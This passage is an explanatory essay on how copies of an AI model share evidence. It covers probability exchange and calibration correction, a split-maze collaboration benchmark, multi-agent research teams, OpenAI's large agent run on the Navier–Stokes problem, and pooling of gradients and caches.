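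Shi and colleagues prove that, for any number of coins, each probability adds one more coin to what both agents know, as long as every sequence of coins leads to a different number. If the first weight is larger than the second, every verdict repeats the first coin. With the three weights above, the verdict differs from the best answer whenever the second coin is tails and the third is heads, which happens a quarter of the time.

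These mistakes reduce accuracy only slightly in this example, because they happen only when the best answer is barely more likely than the alternative, at 55% to 45%. Alice and Bob's final answer is right 72.5% of the time if they exchange probabilities and 70% of the time if they exchange verdicts.

In the model, a copy also has to convey all its coin results in a single number, which requires precision. If the weights start at 1/4 and halve with each coin, the seventh coin changes the estimate by less than one percentage point, so a copy that rounds to whole percentages can't convey how that coin landed. With only a few coins, it would be simpler for Alice to tell Bob how hers landed. Sending a probability is most useful when the evidence is too long to send or the other copy couldn't interpret it.

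### Correcting a copy's probabilities

Alice can decode Bob's number only if he reports his estimate faithfully. Language models may overstate or understate their confidence, and they may also drift towards whatever the previous speaker said. Shi and colleagues represent both habits in one formula:

report = 0.5 + c × (own estimate − 0.5) + λ × (previous message − 0.5).

A faithful speaker has a c of 1 and a λ of 0. Suppose Bob has a c of 0.5 and a λ of 1, so he understates his own view and adds Alice's to it. After she says 70%, he reports 72.5% if his real estimate is 55%, and 87.5% if it is 85%. Alice expects to hear either 55% or 85%. If she hears 72.5% and takes it to mean 85%, the nearer of the two, she concludes that Bob's coin was heads when it was tails.

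Bob's report still contains the information she needs, because 72.5% and 87.5% are easy to tell apart. Someone with a record of past conversations would notice that when Bob says 72.5% after hearing 70%, the answer is yes 55% of the time. Shi and colleagues automate this by training a small network to predict the right answer from a copy's report and the message before it. The copy then sends the network's prediction instead of its own number. This is a practical way to get closer to the conversation calibration that some agreement theorems require. In the coin model, with enough past conversations, the network recovers Bob's estimate exactly for any positive c and any λ.

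The correction needs past cases with known answers, and it can't add information that the original report lacked. If Bob said 70% however his coin landed, no network could recover the result from his report.

### Half a map each

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on language models using a maze task that *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduced to measure how well models work together. Two copies of a model receive the same maze on a 6-by-6 grid, but with different squares hidden, so each sees half of the maze and together they see all of it. In the original version, the copies could write anything to each other for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move.

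Davidson and colleagues also gave each of their 32 models the mazes to solve alone, once with the complete map and once with the two half-maps side by side. A copy with both half-maps has the same information as one whose partner has sent its half-map unchanged. About two thirds of the models did not do significantly worse with the half-maps than with the complete map. Yet nearly all of them did clearly worse when two copies had to talk. GPT-5 did only slightly worse, while some smaller models that could solve the mazes alone did very badly in pairs.

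Some pairs failed because they had no common way to refer to a square. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave the row before the column and the second gave the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so the mismatch wasn't immediately obvious. Identical weights therefore didn't guarantee that the copies would choose the same convention.

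Stronger models tended to settle such matters at the beginning. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, stating where the start was, and asking for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols meant but not how it would number the squares. Across the models, pairs that established more common ground of this kind did better, even after Davidson and colleagues controlled for model family and path length.

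A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze and took no further part. Bringing o3 in later worked less well. When o3 went second in mixed pairs with GPT-4.1 mini, it partly copied the weaker model's style and no longer tried to work out the whole map. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, these pairs averaged 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

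### Which messages worked in the maze?

Shi and colleagues replaced this free conversation with four short messages before each move. They tested GPT-5 and three smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4) on 30 mazes. Each maze had only one correct path, and a single wrong move ended the attempt.

For most of the models, having copies send probabilities worked no better than having them send only their preferred move. GPT-5 and the two GPT-5.4 models did about as well or worse, and GPT-4.1 mini improved slightly. When a network trained on 100 other mazes corrected the probabilities, every model's average success rate after four messages was at least twice as high as with the uncorrected ones.

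A small improvement in each move can double the success rate, because the path from one corner of the grid to the opposite one takes at least ten moves and all of them have to be right. A pair would solve about 6% of ten-move mazes if it chose the right move 75% of the time, and about 11% if it did so 80% of the time. Even with the correction, pairs did far worse than one copy with the complete map.

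Some of the improvement also had little to do with pooling. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, which the network could learn from its training mazes. To check how much this mattered, Shi and colleagues tested a crude rule that split the probability evenly between down and right whenever a copy favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4 nano, the rule did about as well as the network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule after several messages, so it seems to have made the copies' numbers somewhat more informative too.

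A copy's probabilities can also be estimated by sampling. Shi and colleagues drew ten answers from the model each time and sent the share that favoured each move. For GPT-4.1 mini, this worked about as well as correcting a stated probability, though it needed ten responses instead of one. For GPT-5.4 nano, it worked no better than uncorrected stated probabilities, because the samples agreed with one another more than their accuracy justified.

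Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5.4 nano copies did worst when they exchanged the longest messages. When each copy received its partner's full response, the pairs solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4 nano could solve more than 85% of them with the complete map.

This result is weaker evidence against long messages than it may seem. Shi and colleagues tested full responses only on these two small models, which they prompted to hurry. Each copy saw only its partner's latest response, whereas Davidson and colleagues let copies see the whole conversation. In their setup, GPT-4.1 mini still did badly with a copy of itself, but o3 did well.

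A full response can also mix evidence, the squares a copy has seen, with guesses about the hidden squares and a plan based on both. A copy could have sent its whole view of the maze in 36 characters. In hidden profile tasks, groups whose copies passed on their private facts did about as well as one copy with all the facts. Those facts were sentences that any reader could understand without first agreeing on a coordinate system.

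### Teams that pass on what they find

Research suits a group of copies because each can search in a different place and gather private observations. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on difficult search problems. In the teams, one model divided the question among the others and combined their results. It couldn't search the web, so it relied on their reports.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
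| Opus 4.5 alone | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 directing Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 directing Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 directing copies of itself | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 directing copies of itself | 66.5% |

Only the last two rows describe teams of copies. One of these teams scored highest overall and the other lowest, so identical weights alone don't make a good team. Sonnet searchers scored 19 points higher when directed by Opus than by another copy of Sonnet, which suggests that much depends on how the director splits the question and interprets the reports.

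A team can also search and reason more than one copy can, and these scores don't separate that advantage from the benefit of combining what the searchers found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 allows a closer comparison on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Every copy in a team of five or ten saw the full question, had the same tools, could message the others at any time and could use up to one million tokens.

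The team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points higher than the best result for a single copy. Anthropic reported a similar gap on this test for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 86.6% for a team and 83.7% for the best single copy. The larger benefit was speed. Anthropic estimated that teams of five and ten copies of Opus 5 finished 5.6 and 5.9 times faster than a single copy with a limit of ten million tokens. Ten copies with a million tokens each have the same total allowance as that single copy, but costs still rose with the size of the team.

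A single copy can't hold ten million tokens in its context. In Anthropic's ordinary BrowseComp tests, a copy of Opus 5 summarised its context when it reached 200,000 tokens and continued from the summary. The summary is in effect a message from the copy to itself, and the copy can leave out an important detail just as a teammate could. The small gap in accuracy between a team and a single copy is therefore a gap between two ways of compressing evidence.

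Opus 5 teams also rebuilt computer programs from their documentation and a version they could run but whose code they couldn't read. The copies could share working code as well as messages. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one copy took, again by using more tokens.

Anthropic's comparisons don't include a team that runs the same number of searches without exchanging messages and then votes. Such a team would be a good control, because if it did as well as the teams above, the benefit would come from the extra searching.

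### How 10,000 agents shared partial results

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger exchange. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased OpenAI model, proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. They settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics 88 hours after the first agents started.

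Agents could message others in their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. OpenAI later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and then gave the groups new prompts based on them. The successful group received such prompts.

OpenAI also passed results from one problem to another. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After they solved it, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.

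The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, each would have sent about three messages an hour. Most of what the agents wrote was therefore their own work rather than messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

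The agents mostly exchanged reasoning rather than evidence about the world. A useful intermediate result saves everyone else from rediscovering it. Readers can also check a mathematical argument themselves, so they don't need to know how reliable its author is.

OpenAI doesn't report a run in which the agents worked without messages, so we can't tell from its account how much the sharing contributed compared with the computing power and the stronger model. The agents also weren't all strictly copies, because OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

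With so many agents, no copy can read everything. If 10,000 agents each sent a 500-token report to one coordinator, the reports would total five million tokens, too many for a context of one million. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, study a solution in which coordinators form a tree, and each one reads a few reports and passes a summary to the next level. However, mistakes can build up from level to level.

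Suppose the agents at the bottom of the tree are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and each coordinator passes on the majority of three answers. If coordinators misread 10% of messages, the first level of coordinators is right 62% of the time, and further levels raise this towards 94%. If they misread 20%, the first level is right only 59% of the time, and further levels lower this towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. Adding levels makes the final answer more accurate only when coordinators misread fewer than one message in six.

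Copies of one model would need clearer messages than this, because their errors are correlated and a majority vote among three copies corrects fewer of them. A tree that passes on proofs or working code is less fragile than one that passes on verdicts, because a coordinator can catch an error before passing it on.

### What identical weights make possible

Any models can exchange verdicts, probabilities and evidence, but copies can also exchange numbers from inside the model, because those numbers mean the same thing to every copy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) sees this as a major advantage of digital minds over biological ones. Thousands of identical agents can each study different data and then use averaging to share what they have learned. Hinton contrasts them with systems that depend on the quirks of their own hardware, which can pass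 on their knowledge only through slow teaching.

For each example, a training program calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The gradient for a set of examples is the sum of the gradients for each one. So if several copies have the same weights and each calculates the gradient on its own data, the sum of their gradients equals the gradient one copy would have calculated from all the data, apart from rounding.

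A model with a single weight, w, illustrates this. Its error on a number x is (w − x)², so the gradient is 2(w − x). Both copies start with w at 0. Alice's copy sees the numbers 2 and 4, which give a total gradient of −12, and Bob's copy sees 9, which gives −18. The sum is −30, the same gradient that one copy would get from all three numbers. If both copies subtract a sixth of this sum from w, they arrive at 5, which is the average of the three numbers and the value with the lowest total error.

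The result is different if the copies train separately and then average their weights. Alice's copy would settle at 3 and Bob's at 9, which average to 6. Counting Alice's weight twice, because she saw twice as much data, restores the answer of 5 in this example, but no such correction works in general.

Averaging the weights of two accurate copies can produce an inaccurate model. For example, a model might multiply its input by u × v, where the right multiplier is 1. One copy may learn u = 2 and v = 1/2, and another may learn the reverse. Both give the right multiplier, but averaging their weights makes u and v both 1.25, so the averaged model multiplies by about 1.56. Averaging usually does less damage when copies start with identical weights and train only briefly, because their weights stay close. To get exactly the same result as training one model on all their data, the copies have to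 combine their gradients after every step.

Geoffrey Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time they did this (interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). By comparison, a 500-token message from a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens can contain at most about 8,500 bits.

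The comparison makes the copies seem to learn more from one another than they do. By the data processing inequality, a gradient that a copy calculates from one page of text contains no more information about the world than the page does, however many numbers the gradient has. If the page is short, the copy could send the page instead. Exchanging gradients is more useful when each copy has seen far more text than another copy could read.

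Sharing gradients also changes the prior that all the copies start with, so it affects every later task, while a message affects only the copy that reads it. One training step may be too small for the copies to remember a particular fact, but a copy that reads the fact in its context can use it immediately. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so copies that are only answering questions don't pool information this way.

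Copies can share their temporary state without any training. As a model reads, it stores the results of its calculations for each token in a cache, so it doesn't have to repeat them for every new token. If one copy has read a long document, another can load its cache and continue as though it had read the document too. A model with different weights couldn't use the cache without some form of translation.

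Sending Bob a cache of a document instead of its text saves him computation but gives him no extra evidence. It also makes the message much larger. For Llama 3.1 8B at its usual precision, the cache takes up about 131,000 bytes per token, compared with about four for the text. The cache of a 2,000-token document is roughly 260 megabytes, and people can't read it to check what one copy has told another.

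Two caches are also harder to combine than two documents. The numbers a cache stores for each token depend on everything that came before it, so if Alice and Bob read different documents, neither cache reflects the other's document. Joining the caches may therefore miss a connection that one copy would have noticed by reading both documents in turn. To get exactly the state of a copy that has read both, Bob has to load Alice's cache and then reread his own document.
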